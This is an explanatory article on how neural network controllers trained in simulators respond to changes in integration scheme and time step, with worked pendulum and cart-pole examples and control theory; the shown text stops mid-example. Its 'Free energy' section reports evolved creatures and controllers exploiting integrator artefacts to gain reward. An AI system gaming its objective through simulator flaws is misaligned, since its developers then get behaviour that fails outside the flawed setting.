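# Robustness of Neural Network Controllers to Changes in Simulator Scheme and Time Step

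## Controllers, simulators and numerical integration

A controller is a function that takes the current state of a machine and returns an action, such as the torque a motor should apply next. Reinforcement learning researchers usually call it a policy. In a neural network controller, the function is a neural network. A training algorithm sets the network's weights by trying actions, recording a numerical reward for each, and shifting the weights towards actions that earned more. This trial and error can damage hardware, and it is slow. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, estimate that learning a stable walking gait takes tens of millions of interactions, or months of continuous running on a physical robot. Nearly all of the trials therefore take place in a simulator, a program that computes how the machine would move.

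A simulator of this sort approximates the solution to the equations of motion by advancing in small increments of time. The approximate rule it applies at each increment is the integration scheme, and the simulated time that one application covers is the integration step, written $h$. Someone must choose both before training starts, often the person who wrote the benchmark years earlier, and the network learns from the motion that this combination produces.

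The integration scheme and time step are properties of the simulator, not of the machine it models. A controller that has learned to balance a pole should therefore still balance it when the simulator switches to another sound scheme, or to a shorter step that follows the true motion more closely. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) tested this directly in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* by training controllers in one simulator, changing only the scheme or the step, and comparing the scores.

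### The control loop

The physics of a machine under control usually takes the form of a differential equation,

$$s'(t) = f(s(t), a(t)).$$

Here $s$ is the state, a list of numbers that, together with the actions, determines the machine's future motion. For a pendulum, it contains the angle and the angular velocity. The action is $a$, the rate of change of the state is $s'$, and the function $f$ incorporates gravity, the masses, the lengths and the strength of the motor. Time is continuous.

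A simulator replaces this equation with a transition function $F$, which maps a state and an action to the next state, $s_{k+1} = F(s_k, a_k)$. The simulator starts each episode in a random state. At each step, the controller receives the state and returns an action, the simulator holds that action constant while it applies $F$, and a reward function assigns a number $r(s_k, a_k)$ to the state and action. The return is the sum of the rewards over a fixed number of steps. Training looks for weights that maximize the expected return over starting states. Training algorithms usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor slightly below one, while test scores are plain sums.

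In the pendulum and cart-pole experiments of Cyranka and colleagues, both the transition function and the trained network are deterministic. For a given controller and simulator, the return therefore depends only on the starting state.

### Integration schemes

The simplest way to build $F$ is to follow the current rate of change in a straight line for a time $h$:

$$s_{k+1} = s_k + h\,f(s_k, a_k).$$

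This is explicit Euler, abbreviated E. For a mechanical system it helps to split the state into a position $q$ and a velocity $v$, with an acceleration $\alpha_k$ that the simulator computes from the old state and the action. Explicit Euler then reads

$$q_{k+1} = q_k + h\,v_k, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k + h\,\alpha_k.$$

Semi-implicit Euler, abbreviated SI, updates the velocity first and moves the position with the new velocity:

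$$v_{k+1} = v_k + h\,\alpha_k, \qquad q_{k+1} = q_k + h\,v_{k+1}.$$

The formulas differ in one subscript. Substituting the velocity update into the position update shows that, from the same starting point, one step of SI gives a position $h^2\alpha_k$ greater than one step of E, while the velocities agree. At $h = 0.05$, $h^2$ is 0.0025.

A scheme has order of accuracy $p$ if the error it accumulates over a fixed stretch of simulated time shrinks in proportion to $h^p$ as $h$ goes to zero. E and SI are both first-order, so halving the step roughly halves the error and doubles the computation. The classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta scheme, RK4, evaluates $f$ four times within each step, once at the start, twice near the middle and once near the end, and advances the state by a weighted average of the four values. Halving its step divides the error by about sixteen. These rates require $f$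 to be smooth, and it is not smooth where a speed limit takes effect or a foot hits the ground.

Implicit schemes use the acceleration at the end of the step, where the state is still unknown, so each step requires solving an equation. Most simulators solve it only approximately. MuJoCo's *Computation* explains that this physics engine expands the acceleration to first order in the velocity and takes a single step of Newton's method. The extra work improves stability, because strong damping can make an explicit method diverge at a step length where an implicit one remains stable.

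### The pendulum

The first of the two test problems is a rod on a pivot with a motor at the pivot. The controller must swing the rod up and keep it there. With the angle $\theta$ measured from upright, and with rod length 1, mass 1 and gravity 10, the angular acceleration is

$$\theta'' = 15 \sin\theta + 3u,$$

where $u$ is the motor torque. The simulator clips the torque to the range from −2 to 2 and the angular velocity $\omega = \theta'$ to the range from −8 to 8. At full torque the motor contributes 6 and gravity can contribute 15, so the motor can hold the rod still only where $|\sin\theta| \le 0.4$, which near the top means within about 24 degrees of vertical. From most other positions it cannot simply push the rod up; it has to build up a swing.

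The Farama Foundation's current documentation, *Pendulum*, gives the reward per step as $-(\theta^2 + 0.1\,\omega^2 + 0.001\,u^2)$, with the angle wrapped into the range from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. The best possible reward is 0, for standing upright and motionless with the motor off, and the worst is about −16.3. Each episode starts at a random angle with an angular velocity between −1 and 1 and lasts 200 steps. A rod that hangs straight down for a whole episode receives $-\pi^2$ per step, for a return of about −1,974, which is a useful reference point for judging scores. The network receives $\omega$ and, instead of the raw angle, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, which avoid the jump from $\pi$ to $-\pi$.

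The native simulator, meaning the one used for training, is SI with $h = 0.05$. An episode therefore covers ten simulated seconds.

A single step worked by hand shows how the schemes differ. The rod starts 30 degrees from upright, so $\theta = 0.5236$ and $\sin\theta = 0.5$. It is moving towards the top at $\omega = -1$, and the motor is pushing the same way at full torque, $u = -2$. The acceleration is $15 \times 0.5 - 6 = 1.5$, which is positive because gravity outweighs the motor's torque. Both schemes give the new velocity as $-1 + 0.05 \times 1.5 = -0.925$. Explicit Euler updates the angle with the old velocity, giving $0.5236 - 0.05 \times 1 = 0.4736$. Semi-implicit Euler uses the new velocity, giving $0.5236 - 0.05 \times 0.925 = 0.4773$. The two angles differ by about 0.0037, which is $h^2$ times the acceleration, as the algebra predicts.

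With the torque still at −2, the same 0.05 seconds can also be covered in two steps of 0.025, or in one step of RK4:

| Scheme | Steps taken | Angle after 0.05 s | Angular velocity after 0.05 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 of 0.05 | 0.4736 | −0.9250 |
| E | 2 of 0.025 | 0.4745 | −0.9332 |
| SI | 1 of 0.05 | 0.4773 | −0.9250 |
| SI | 2 of 0.025 | 0.4762 | −0.9329 |
| RK4 | 1 of 0.05 | 0.4752 | −0.9410 |
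| Exact motion | – | 0.4752 | −0.9410 |

E leaves the rod slightly too close to the top, and SI slightly too far from it. Both have a velocity error of 0.016, and halving the step reduces it to about 0.008, as expected for first-order schemes. RK4 matches the exact motion to four decimal places.

After a second full step with the same torque, the velocities also differ (−0.8829 under E and −0.8804 under SI) because gravity now acts at two different angles. These differences are tiny but can accumulate over the 200 steps of an episode. However, the controller computes each torque from the state it receives, so it may correct them as they arise. Which effect is stronger depends on the controller and cannot be determined from the formulas of the schemes.

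In SI the simulator clips the new velocity to the speed limit before it updates the angle, so the limit affects the angle in the same step, rather than one step later as in E.

### The cart-pole swing-up

In the second problem a pole hangs from a hinge on a cart, and the controller pushes the cart along a track so as to swing the pole up and balance it. The state has four numbers: cart position $x$, pole angle $\theta$ from upright, and their velocities. The controller outputs a number $u$ between −1 and 1, and the force on the cart is $F_c = 10u$. The constants are pole mass $m_p = 0.5$, cart mass $m_c = 0.5$, pole length $l = 0.6$, gravity $g = 9.82$ and friction coefficient $b = 0.1$. Write $M = m_p + m_c$ for the total mass, $N = F_c - b x'$ for the force on the cart after friction, and $D = 4M - 3 m_p \cos^2\theta$. The accelerations are then

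$$\theta'' = \frac{3}{l D}\left[\,2 M g \sin\theta + \cos\theta\,\bigl(2N - m_p l\,\theta'^2 \sin\theta\bigr)\right],$$

$$x'' = \frac{1}{D}\left[\,4N + m_p \sin\theta\,\bigl(3 g \cos\theta - 2 l\,\theta'^2\bigr)\right].$$

(The appendix of Cyranka and colleagues prints the sum $m_p + l$ where these formulas multiply the two. A mass plus a length makes no physical sense, and the product makes the units agree.)

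The reward per step is $\cos\theta$, which is 1 when the pole is upright and −1 when it hangs straight down. An episode runs for 500 steps or ends early if the cart leaves its allowed stretch of track, so the return lies between −500 and 500. The native simulator is E with $h = 0.01$, so a full episode covers five simulated seconds.

The pendulum test moves a controller trained with SI to E, and the cart-pole test does the reverse. Testing in both directions is a modest safeguard against mistaking a defect of one scheme for a general law.

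### Integration step and control period

In both problems the simulator takes one integration step per action, but a simulator can also hold an action constant for several steps. In the table above, for example, the torque stayed constant over two steps of 0.025. The control period is the simulated time for which one action stays constant. It equals the integration step times the number of steps per action, which benchmark code calls the frame skip or action repeat.

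The distinction matters because shortening the integration step may also change how often the controller acts. Suppose the pendulum simulator goes from $h = 0.05$ to $h = 0.025$. If each action now covers two steps, the control period stays at 0.05 seconds and only the numerical error changes. If each action still covers one step, the numerical error changes and the controller also acts twice as often. Cyranka and colleagues tied the control period to $h$, so their results for shorter steps mix the two effects. Their comparisons of E with SI at the same $h$ avoid this problem.

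RK4 evaluates the dynamics several times within a step. In the usual reinforcement learning loop, the action stays constant through all of those evaluations, but a feedback law that runs inside the simulator will run several times per step. MuJoCo's programming guide describes this complication.

### What common benchmarks fix

An engineer has to choose how often the controller acts on a physical robot, but benchmarks come with this rate already set, and most users never change it.

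The pendulum is one of the classic control tasks in Gymnasium, a library of reinforcement learning environments that the Farama Foundation maintains as the successor to OpenAI Gym. Another is CartPole, where the controller must balance a pole. Its code has a branch for each Euler scheme, as shown in the continuous-action copy that jeremybk21 (2023) posted on GitHub.

Gymnasium's robot tasks run on MuJoCo, the dominant engine in this research. Kaup, Wolff and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Nine Physics Engines for Reinforcement Learning Research*, counted 3,541 machine learning publications that had cited MuJoCo's founding paper by September 2023, more than for any of the other eight engines. In these tasks the control period is the frame skip times the time step in the model file, and Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* recommends keeping it between 0.01 and 0.1 seconds.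 Farama Foundation gives the default for Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, as four steps of 0.002 seconds, or 0.008 seconds, which is just below that range. For Half Cheetah, a two-legged runner in the plane, EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)*, the documentation of a third-party port, lists a frame skip of 5, and older versions of Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* give the step as 0.01 seconds, which would make the control period 0.05 seconds.

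| Task | Integration step (s) | Steps per action | Control period (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Hopper | 0.002 | 4 | 0.008 |
| Half Cheetah | 0.01 | 5 | 0.05 |

The DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of MuJoCo tasks, also sets the time step separately for each robot. The planar walker's model file uses 0.0025 seconds and the cheetah's uses 0.01 seconds. Neither file specifies an integration scheme, so both use MuJoCo's default.

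MuJoCo offers five integration schemes. Despite its name, "Euler" is semi-implicit, and it treats joint damping implicitly. "Implicit" and "implicitfast" extend the implicit treatment to other forces that depend on velocity. "Implicitfast" omits some of the terms that take more computation, and the manual recommends it for most models. The fourth scheme is RK4. The fifth, "discrete", was added in September 2026 and combines integration with the solver for contacts and other constraints. MuJoCo keeps "Euler" for compatibility with older models, so a project that follows the manual's current advice may well use a different scheme from the benchmark it compares itself with.

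MuJoCo does not offer explicit Euler because its developers consider the semi-implicit version "strictly better". Anyone who wants to repeat the comparison of E with SI on a MuJoCo robot would therefore have to take the accelerations from the engine and write the update themselves, which the manual describes as easy. DART, another engine, also takes semi-implicit steps by default, according to its *Numerical Methods Primer*. A switch from SI to E is thus a harsher test than most users of modern engines will ever impose on a controller by accident, while a switch between two of MuJoCo's own schemes is common.

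Published papers often give no clue to any of this. Kaup and colleagues complain that reinforcement learning researchers frequently leave their simulation pipeline undescribed.

### What robustness means here

The pendulum controller is trained on the transition function $F_{\text{train}}(\text{SI}, 0.05)$ and might be tested on another, such as $F_{\text{test}}(\text{E}, 0.05)$. The experiment runs the controller with frozen weights on both and compares the returns. Machine learning researchers call this zero-shot transfer, because the controller gets no further training in the new simulator. If both runs begin from the same starting state, any difference in return comes from the simulator. When the time steps differ, the raw returns are not directly comparable, because ten seconds contain 400 rewards at $h = 0.025$ but 200 at $h = 0.05$, so the sum roughly doubles even if the rod moves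 in exactly the same way. Weighting each reward by the simulated time it covers gives a time-normalised return, which removes this artefact.

Cyranka and colleagues call a controller robust if it meets two conditions. Its average return must hold up when the scheme or time step changes at test time, and there must be no open set of trajectories with returns far below the average, meaning no bad trajectory whose near neighbours are all bad too. The second condition is needed because an average can hide rare failures. For example, a pendulum controller that scores −150 from 99 starting states and −2,000 from the hundredth averages −168.5, which looks good. An isolated bad trajectory hardly matters in practice because the smallest disturbance would move a real run off it, but real runs can end up in an open set of bad trajectories.

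Training a new controller at each step size measures how well the training algorithm works at each setting, not how well a fixed controller tolerates a change in step size. Each controller could perform well at the step size it was trained on and still fail at a neighboring one. Conversely, a controller with frozen weights may transfer well to a step size at which training from scratch would have gone badly.

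Changing the mass of the pole or the friction of the track also puts a frozen controller into an altered simulator, but it changes $f$, and so the machine being simulated. A new scheme or step changes only the approximation to $f$. Bao and colleagues make the same distinction in their list of reasons why simulated robots differ from real ones, separating discretisation and integration schemes from errors in the model of the robot and its surroundings. In principle, the two kinds of change can be told apart by holding the control period constant and letting $h$ shrink towards zero, because E, SI and RK4 will then converge on the same motion, while two pendulums of different mass will not. The distinction is less sharp at the step sizes that benchmarks use, because the error of a scheme can add or remove energy much as a change in friction would.

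## How the integration scheme changes the simulated physics

What numerical analysts call the modified equation is an equation of motion whose exact solution passes through the points that the simulator computes. For control, it describes the error of an integration scheme more usefully than the usual measure, which is a distance such as the angle between the simulated rod and a real one after one second. A controller trained in the simulator learns to control the system that the modified equation describes rather than the original system. Changing the scheme or time step changes the modified equation, and so changes the system being controlled.

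For explicit Euler, the first correction takes little algebra. Suppose the simulated points lie on a solution of $s' = f(s) + h f_1(s)$, where the action stays constant over the step and $f_1$ is still unknown. A Taylor expansion over one step gives

$$s(t+h) = s + h f + h^2\left(f_1 + \tfrac{1}{2} f' f\right) + \dots,$$

with $f'$ the matrix of partial derivatives of $f$. Explicit Euler produces $s + hf$ and nothing more, so $f_1$ must equal $-\tfrac{1}{2} f' f$. The same matching yields further terms in $h^2$, $h^3$ and so on. For a linear equation and a small enough step the series converges, and the modified equation is exact. For a nonlinear equation it generally diverges, but at small $h$ its first few terms still describe the simulated motion much better than the original equation does.

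### A hanging pendulum that gains energy

Gymnasium's pendulum with the motor off is a good test, because its energy should stay constant. Let $\varphi$ be the angle from straight down and $v$ the angular velocity. For small swings the equation is $\varphi'' = -15\varphi$, the rod swings back and forth every 1.62 seconds, and its energy is proportional to $v^2 + 15\varphi^2$. One step of explicit Euler gives $\varphi_1 = \varphi + hv$ and $v_1 = v - 15h\varphi$. When these go into the energy, the cross terms cancel:

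$$v_1^2 + 15\varphi_1^2 = (1 + 15h^2)\,(v^2 + 15\varphi^2).$$

The energy therefore grows by the factor $1 + 15h^2$ at every step, wherever the rod is in its swing. At $h = 0.05$ the factor is 1.0375, and the 20 steps in each second multiply the energy by 2.09. At $h = 0.025$ the factor is 1.009375, and the 40 steps in each second multiply it by 1.45. With nothing driving it, a one-degree swing at the longer step would grow to almost 40 degrees by the end of a ten-second episode.

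Since this equation is linear, its modified equation is exact. The matrix that advances the state by one step has eigenvalues $1 \pm ih\sqrt{15}$, and their logarithms divided by $h$ give the growth rate and frequency of the simulated motion. At $h = 0.05$ the angle follows

$$\varphi'' = -14.77\,\varphi + 0.736\,\varphi'.$$

Gravity is slightly too weak. The last term matters more because it is friction with the wrong sign, so it pushes the rod in the direction it is already moving.

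Semi-implicit Euler does not have this fault. Its step is $v_1 = v - 15h\varphi$ followed by $\varphi_1 = \varphi + hv_1$, and it conserves the quantity

$$Q = v^2 + 15\varphi^2 - 15h\,\varphi v.$$

To check this, we write $Q$ for the new state and substitute for $\varphi_1$, which gives $v_1^2 + 15\varphi^2 + 15h\varphi v_1$. Substituting for $v_1$ then gives back the old $Q$. The true energy differs from $Q$ only by the term $15h\varphi v$, which changes sign as the rod swings, so the energy oscillates about a fixed level. This holds as long as $h\sqrt{15}$ is below 2, which means $h$ below about half a second. The modified equation has slightly stronger gravity and no friction term.

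| Step (s) | Motion under E | Energy growth per second under E | Motion under SI | Energy fluctuation under SI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $\varphi'' = -14.77\varphi + 0.736\varphi'$ | 2.09-fold | $\varphi'' = -15.05\varphi$ | about ±10% |
| 0.025 | $\varphi'' = -14.94\varphi + 0.373\varphi'$ | 1.45-fold | $\varphi'' = -15.01\varphi$ | about ±5% |
| 0.01 | $\varphi'' = -14.99\varphi + 0.150\varphi'$ | 1.16-fold | $\varphi'' = -15.00\varphi$ | about ±2% |

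Both schemes are first-order, and by that measure they are equally good. Their errors do quite different things to the physics.

### Forces computed from an old position

The reason for the difference becomes visible if one removes the velocities from the formulas and writes each scheme in terms of successive positions. Let $\alpha(q, v)$ be the acceleration, including whatever the controller contributes, and let $d_k = (q_k - q_{k-1})/h$. Then

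$$\text{SI:}\quad q_{k+1} - 2q_k + q_{k-1} = h^2\,\alpha(q_k,\, d_k),$$

$$\text{E:}\quad q_{k+1} - 2q_k + q_{k-1} = h^2\,\alpha(q_{k-1},\, d_k).$$

Explicit Euler differs only in computing the force from the rod's position one step earlier. This delay makes the restoring force too strong when the rod moves towards the bottom and too weak when it moves away, which adds energy over a full swing.

For the whole pendulum, replacing the old position by $\theta - h\theta'$ gives, to first order in $h$,

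$$\theta'' = 15\sin\theta + 3u - 15h\cos\theta\,\theta'.$$

The extra term adds energy when the rod is below the horizontal, where $\cos\theta$ is negative, and removes it when the rod is above. At $h = 0.05$, it creates a friction coefficient of about −0.75 per second at the bottom and +0.75 at the top.

A run with the motor off shows how much this matters for a swing-up. The rod starts at the bottom with angular velocity $\sqrt{60} \approx 7.75$, exactly enough for a real rod to reach the top and stop. With $h = 0.05$, semi-implicit Euler carries it over the top at about 0.6 radians per second, an energy error of 0.6%. Explicit Euler carries it over at about 2.5 radians per second, with 11% too much energy. At full torque the motor could remove that surplus in roughly half a radian of travel, so a controller that starts braking in time can recover, but one that has learned to coast through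 the last part of the swing will overshoot.

After one step, the positions given by the two schemes differ by $h^2$ times the acceleration. The pendulum's acceleration is at most $15 + 6 = 21$ radians per second squared, when the rod is horizontal and the motor pushes downwards at full torque, so the gap is at most 0.0525 radians (3 degrees) at $h = 0.05$ and 0.013 radians at $h = 0.025$. Halving the step divides the gap per step by four but doubles the number of steps, so the accumulated difference only halves. In the cart-pole, a full push on a hanging pole produces about 40 radians per second squared, but at $h = 0.01$ the gap per step is only 0.004 radians.

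The same formulas also apply to the controller's feedback. Suppose a controller makes the rod near the top behave like a damped spring, $\theta'' = -k\theta - d\theta'$, and acts once per integration step. Under E, the position is one step out of date, so the spring term becomes $-k(\theta - h\theta')$ and the damping falls from $d$ to about $d - hk$. With $k = 40$, $d = 8$ and $h = 0.05$, a disturbance shrinks in half a second to about 8% of its size under SI and 17% under E, so recovery under E is slower but still safe. With lighter damping, $d = 1.5$, an oscillation shrinks to 46% of its size each second under SI but grows by 28% each second under E. Reducing the step to $h = 0.025$ makes E stable for this controller too. High-gain controllers with little damping are therefore the most likely to fail when the scheme changes from SI to E.

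### Where trajectories part

*Continuous-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Yıldız, Heinonen and Lähdesmäki, 2021) compared integrators on the cart-pole swing-up using a single controller. With an accurate solver, the controller swung the pole up and balanced it. With coarse Euler and Runge–Kutta discretisations taken from published benchmarks, the trajectories departed from the accurate one near the upright position.

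One would expect this divergence near the upright position, which is an unstable balance point. In Gymnasium's pendulum, a small uncorrected difference in angle grows tenfold there in about 0.6 seconds. However, the example shows only one controller and does not compare average returns. Their framework also lets the action change continuously, whereas the usual benchmarks hold it constant for a whole step, so part of the divergence may come from the control period.

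In a supplementary test, Yıldız and colleagues ran twenty controllers, some good and some poor, and measured how far each solver's results deviated from a very accurate Runge–Kutta reference. A single Euler step per transition gave large errors, while adaptive-step solvers and fixed-step solvers with enough intermediate steps had almost no error. For low-dimensional systems without contact, a modest amount of extra computation therefore removes the problem.

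RK4 can still be inaccurate if the time step is long. Gymnasium's Acrobot, a pendulum with two links, uses RK4 with a step of 0.2 seconds. In *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026) measured how far its energy drifts when it should stay constant. The relative drift was 0.36% at the standard step, 0.0004% at 0.05 seconds, and about 0.0000015% at 0.01 seconds. They tried to use energy conservation to detect wrong masses and lengths in simulators, but this failed at the standard step because the integrator violated conservation more than a 30% error in a link's mass or length did. At 0.05 seconds, they could detect errors as small as 0.1%.

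They also audited simulator releases by giving pairs of them the same starting state and the same sequence of actions. For the inverted double pendulum, a chaotic system, thirteen pairs ended up far apart, even though the equations and the integrator were the same throughout. After the first step, these pairs had differed by at most $2.2 \times 10^{-16}$, the size of a rounding error, and the gap then grew tenfold every 32 steps. A large separation late in a run with prescribed actions is therefore a poor measure of how different two simulators are, and the difference after the first step is a better one. Feedback from a controller can suppress such growth.

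### Speed limits, stiff joints and contact

The modified equation relies on a smooth $f$ and a small $h$. Several ordinary features of simulators violate one or the other.

Clipping has the mildest effect. A pendulum that falls from rest at the top reaches 7.75 radians per second at the bottom, just under the speed limit of 8, so the limit caps the energy that explicit Euler can add. While the rod moves at the limit and gravity or the motor would accelerate it further, both schemes move it by exactly 0.4 radians per step. Once the motor reaches its torque limit, small changes in position no longer change the torque, and the damped-spring calculation above does not apply.

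If a stiff joint is modelled as a spring with $\varphi'' = -k\varphi$, explicit Euler multiplies its energy by $1 + kh^2$ per step, so the error depends on $h\sqrt{k}$ and not on $h$ alone. A joint that vibrates at about 16 cycles per second has $k = 10{,}000$. At $h = 0.01$, explicit Euler doubles this joint's energy at every step, whereas the same step size gave the hanging pendulum only 16% extra energy per second. SI keeps the vibration bounded at this step size but makes it about 5% too fast, and above $h = 0.02$ SI also diverges. A single stiff part can therefore mean that the whole robot has to be simulated with a short step or an implicit scheme.

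Contact is harder because the force is not a function of the state. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) sets out the rule for rigid bodies, known as the Signorini condition. The ground can push a foot but cannot pull it, and it stops pushing the instant the foot lifts off. On a graph of force against separation speed, the rule appears as a vertical line meeting a horizontal one. Friction has a similar jump where a foot changes from sticking to sliding.

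Most robotics simulators advance in fixed steps regardless of when contacts occur, because predicting every collision in a complex scene would take too much computation. A foot descending at 2 metres per second moves 2 centimetres in a step of 0.01 seconds, so it can be up to 2 centimetres inside the floor when the simulator first registers the contact. The error depends on where in the step the impact falls, so a slightly shorter step can give a worse result. For the same reason, as Le Lidec and colleagues point out, advanced implicit integrators lose their higher order of accuracy when bodies collide, although they remain stable under stiff forces.

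The simulator must then push the foot back out. A common method, the Baumgarte correction, adds a separation speed proportional to the penetration depth divided by the time step $h$. Halving the step therefore doubles the correction speed for the same depth, so shortening the step to reduce numerical error also changes the contact law.

Other methods soften the contact. One replaces the jump with a spring and damper, which brings back the problem of stiffness. Bao and colleagues warn that such contacts, if poorly tuned, can exaggerate impacts or drain energy. MuJoCo drops the strict rule that two bodies can have a contact force or a gap between them, but not both. This makes contacts soft and the problem easier to optimise. Physics and numerics overlap here. Le Lidec and colleagues show that a small amount of compliance in the material changes the equations in the same way as a term added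 purely to help the solver.

### Contact solvers that stop early

Even with the scheme, time step and contact law fixed, the simulator has to solve for the contact forces. It repeatedly improves a guess until the remaining error is below a tolerance or the number of iterations reaches a limit. Users who train on graphics processors often lower that limit to gain speed.

A discussion on MuJoCo's GitHub page shows what this can cost. Balint-H (2024), in *Causes of different behaviour in MJX and CPU MuJoCo*, had trained a humanoid to run in MJX, the version of MuJoCo for graphics processors, and moved the controller without retraining to the ordinary version. Episodes ended at a fall or after 500 decisions. Over 20 random seeds, the results were:

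| Simulator | Episodes that lasted all 500 decisions | Mean length | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MJX (training) | 19 of 20 | 479 | 4,568 |
| MuJoCo on CPU | 4 of 20 | 338 | 1,476 |

One of MJX's developers later replied to Balint-H and explained one thing that can impede such transfers. The two solvers compute nearly the same forces if they run to convergence. If they stop early, their forces can differ, partly because MJX searches along each direction slightly differently. The remaining error is systematic and recurs with every footfall, so training can adapt the gait to it. The developer advised training with the default solver settings or finishing training with a stricter solver.

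The diagnosis is plausible, but nobody in the thread reported rerunning this humanoid with the defaults restored. The two versions also differ in floating-point precision, which may have contributed. Another user reported that, with matching settings, the two engines agreed to machine precision and controllers transferred between them. The developer considers early stopping acceptable for many purposes, including training for real robots, where some noise in the physics can help.

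### Free energy

A search procedure that rewards speed or height will favour any source of energy it finds, including one that is only an artefact of the integrator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, includes two clear examples.

The first comes from Karl Sims, who in the 1990s evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures together. An early version of the simulator used a simple Euler method, which was adequate for ordinary movement. Some of the swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts very rapidly, and the accumulated integration error propelled them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The spring formula suggests why rapid twitching helped. At a fixed step, explicit Euler adds energy at a rate roughly proportional to the square of the frequency, so a movement five times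 as fast gains energy about 25 times as quickly. The creatures' joints were more complicated than a spring, but they had the same incentive to move quickly.

In the second case, evolution could influence the time step. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of cells in a simulator that chose a longer time step for bodies with fewer cells. Robots with very few cells took over the population. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision, and the corrective force then threw them upwards. The robots used the energy from these corrections to vibrate across the floor. The researchers had to add damping at the ground, raise the minimum body size and change the rule for the time step.

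Both cases involve simulators cruder than today's and a search over bodies as well as controllers, so they do not establish how often a neural network controller for a fixed robot does the same. The humanoid in MJX is a more recent but weaker parallel, because its gait probably depended on unfinished solver output, but nobody has shown that the gait drew energy from that output.

In the standard benchmarks, integration error can be large enough to help a controller. If the pendulum ran under explicit Euler at $h = 0.05$, the error would give a rod passing the bottom at 4 radians per second an extra acceleration of about 3 radians per second squared, half of what the motor can supply at full torque. The pendulum's native scheme is SI, so its controllers train without this help. The cart-pole's native scheme is explicit Euler with a step of 0.01 seconds. Under that scheme, a pole making small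 swings below a free cart gains about 48% in energy every second, and the controllers that Cyranka and colleagues trained on it learned to use the added energy to swing the pole up.

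## When a controller built on one approximation works on another

Control engineers faced this problem before deep learning, in sampled-data control. There, a computer measures a machine's state at regular intervals and holds its action constant until the next measurement. Engineers usually can't write down the exact motion of a nonlinear machine over one interval, so they design the controller on an approximate model, often explicit Euler, and then run it on the real machine.

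In *Sufficient conditions for stabilization of sampled-data nonlinear systems via discrete-time approximations*, Nešić, Teel and Kokotović (2000) studied when controllers designed on approximate models also stabilise the exact ones. They consider a family of controllers $u_h$, one for each step $h$, where $h$ is both the integration step and the control period, as in Gymnasium's pendulum. Each controller stabilises its own approximate model $F^a_h$, meaning it drives the state to a target at $x = 0$. Even for linear machines, these controllers can fail to stabilise the exact models $F^e_h$ however small $h$ is, so the theorem needs further conditions.

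### The conditions

One-step consistency limits the gap between the two models after a single step from the same state:

$$|F^e_h(x, u_h(x)) - F^a_h(x, u_h(x))| \le h\,\rho(h), \qquad \rho(h) \to 0 \text{ as } h \to 0.$$

The gap between two schemes over one step must be small compared with $h$, because the motion in one step is proportional to $h$. Explicit and semi-implicit Euler differ by $h^2$ times the acceleration, so they meet this condition as long as the acceleration stays bounded.

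The next condition concerns a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that falls at every step, as energy does in a machine with friction. There must be a function $V_h$ for each $h$ with

$$\alpha_1(|x|) \le V_h(x) \le \alpha_2(|x|), \qquad V_h(F^a_h(x, u_h(x))) - V_h(x) \le -h\,\alpha_3(|x|),$$

and $|V_h(x) - V_h(z)| \le M|x - z|$ on any bounded region away from the target. The functions $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ are zero at zero and increase with distance. They and the constant $M$ must be the same for every small $h$, which is what "uniform in the step" means.

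Finally, on any bounded region, the controller's actions must satisfy $|u_h(x)| \le B$, with the same bound $B$ for every small $h$. Nešić and Teel, in *A framework for stabilization of nonlinear sampled-data systems*, list this condition separately so that an engineer can check consistency for the machine and the scheme before designing a controller.

The core of the proof is one inequality. Moving from the approximate model to the exact one changes $V_h$ by at most $M$ times the one-step gap, so

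$$V_h(F^e_h(x, u_h(x))) - V_h(x) \le -h\,\alpha_3(|x|) + M h\,\rho(h).$$

Both terms contain a factor $h$, but the second also contains $\rho(h)$, so when $h$ is small the first term is larger and $V_h$ still decreases. Very close to the target, $\alpha_3(|x|)$ is nearly zero and the error term is larger. This argument does not require $F^e_h$ to be exact, and it also covers a move from SI to E.

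### Semiglobal practical stability

The conclusion of the theorem has a technical name, and Nešić and Teel, in *Stabilization of sampled-data nonlinear systems via backstepping on their Euler approximate model*, define it compactly. Choose any starting region, of radius $D$, and any tolerance $\nu > 0$. Then there is a step $h^*$ such that, for every $h$ below $h^*$ and every start with $|x_0| \le D$,

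$$|x_k| \le \beta(|x_0|, kh) + \nu,$$

where $\beta$ increases with the starting distance and falls to zero with time. "Semiglobal" means that $D$ can be as large as one likes, though a larger $D$ may need a smaller $h^*$. "Practical" means that the state ends up within $\nu$ of the target and may never settle on it.

Nešić, Teel and Kokotović illustrate the semiglobal part with the unstable system $x' = x^3 + u$. A controller designed on the Euler model makes that model obey $x_{k+1} = (1-h)x_k$, which converges from every starting point when $h$ is below 1. They then simulate the real system accurately with this controller and with one designed on a second-order model, and estimate the range of starting points from which the system converges in each case.

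| Control period | Range with the Euler design | Range with the second-order design |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ±19.1 | ±21 |
| 0.1 | ±5.1 | ±5.8 |
| 0.5 | ±1.8 | ±2.3 |
| 1 | ±1.0 | ±1.5 |

Someone who tested the Euler design only on the Euler model would see no limit at all at periods of 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5.

The theorem gives a value for $h^*$ only if one knows $V_h$, $M$ and $\rho$, so it does not establish whether a benchmark's step of 0.05 is small enough. It also concerns distance from the target, and a controller that reaches the target in both simulators can still collect different returns on the way.

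### A controller that works only under explicit Euler

The simplest counterexample in the 2000 paper is a frictionless cart on a track, with position $x_1$, velocity $x_2$ and an acceleration $u$ that the controller chooses. The controller is

$$u_h(x) = -\frac{x_1 + 2x_2}{h}.$$

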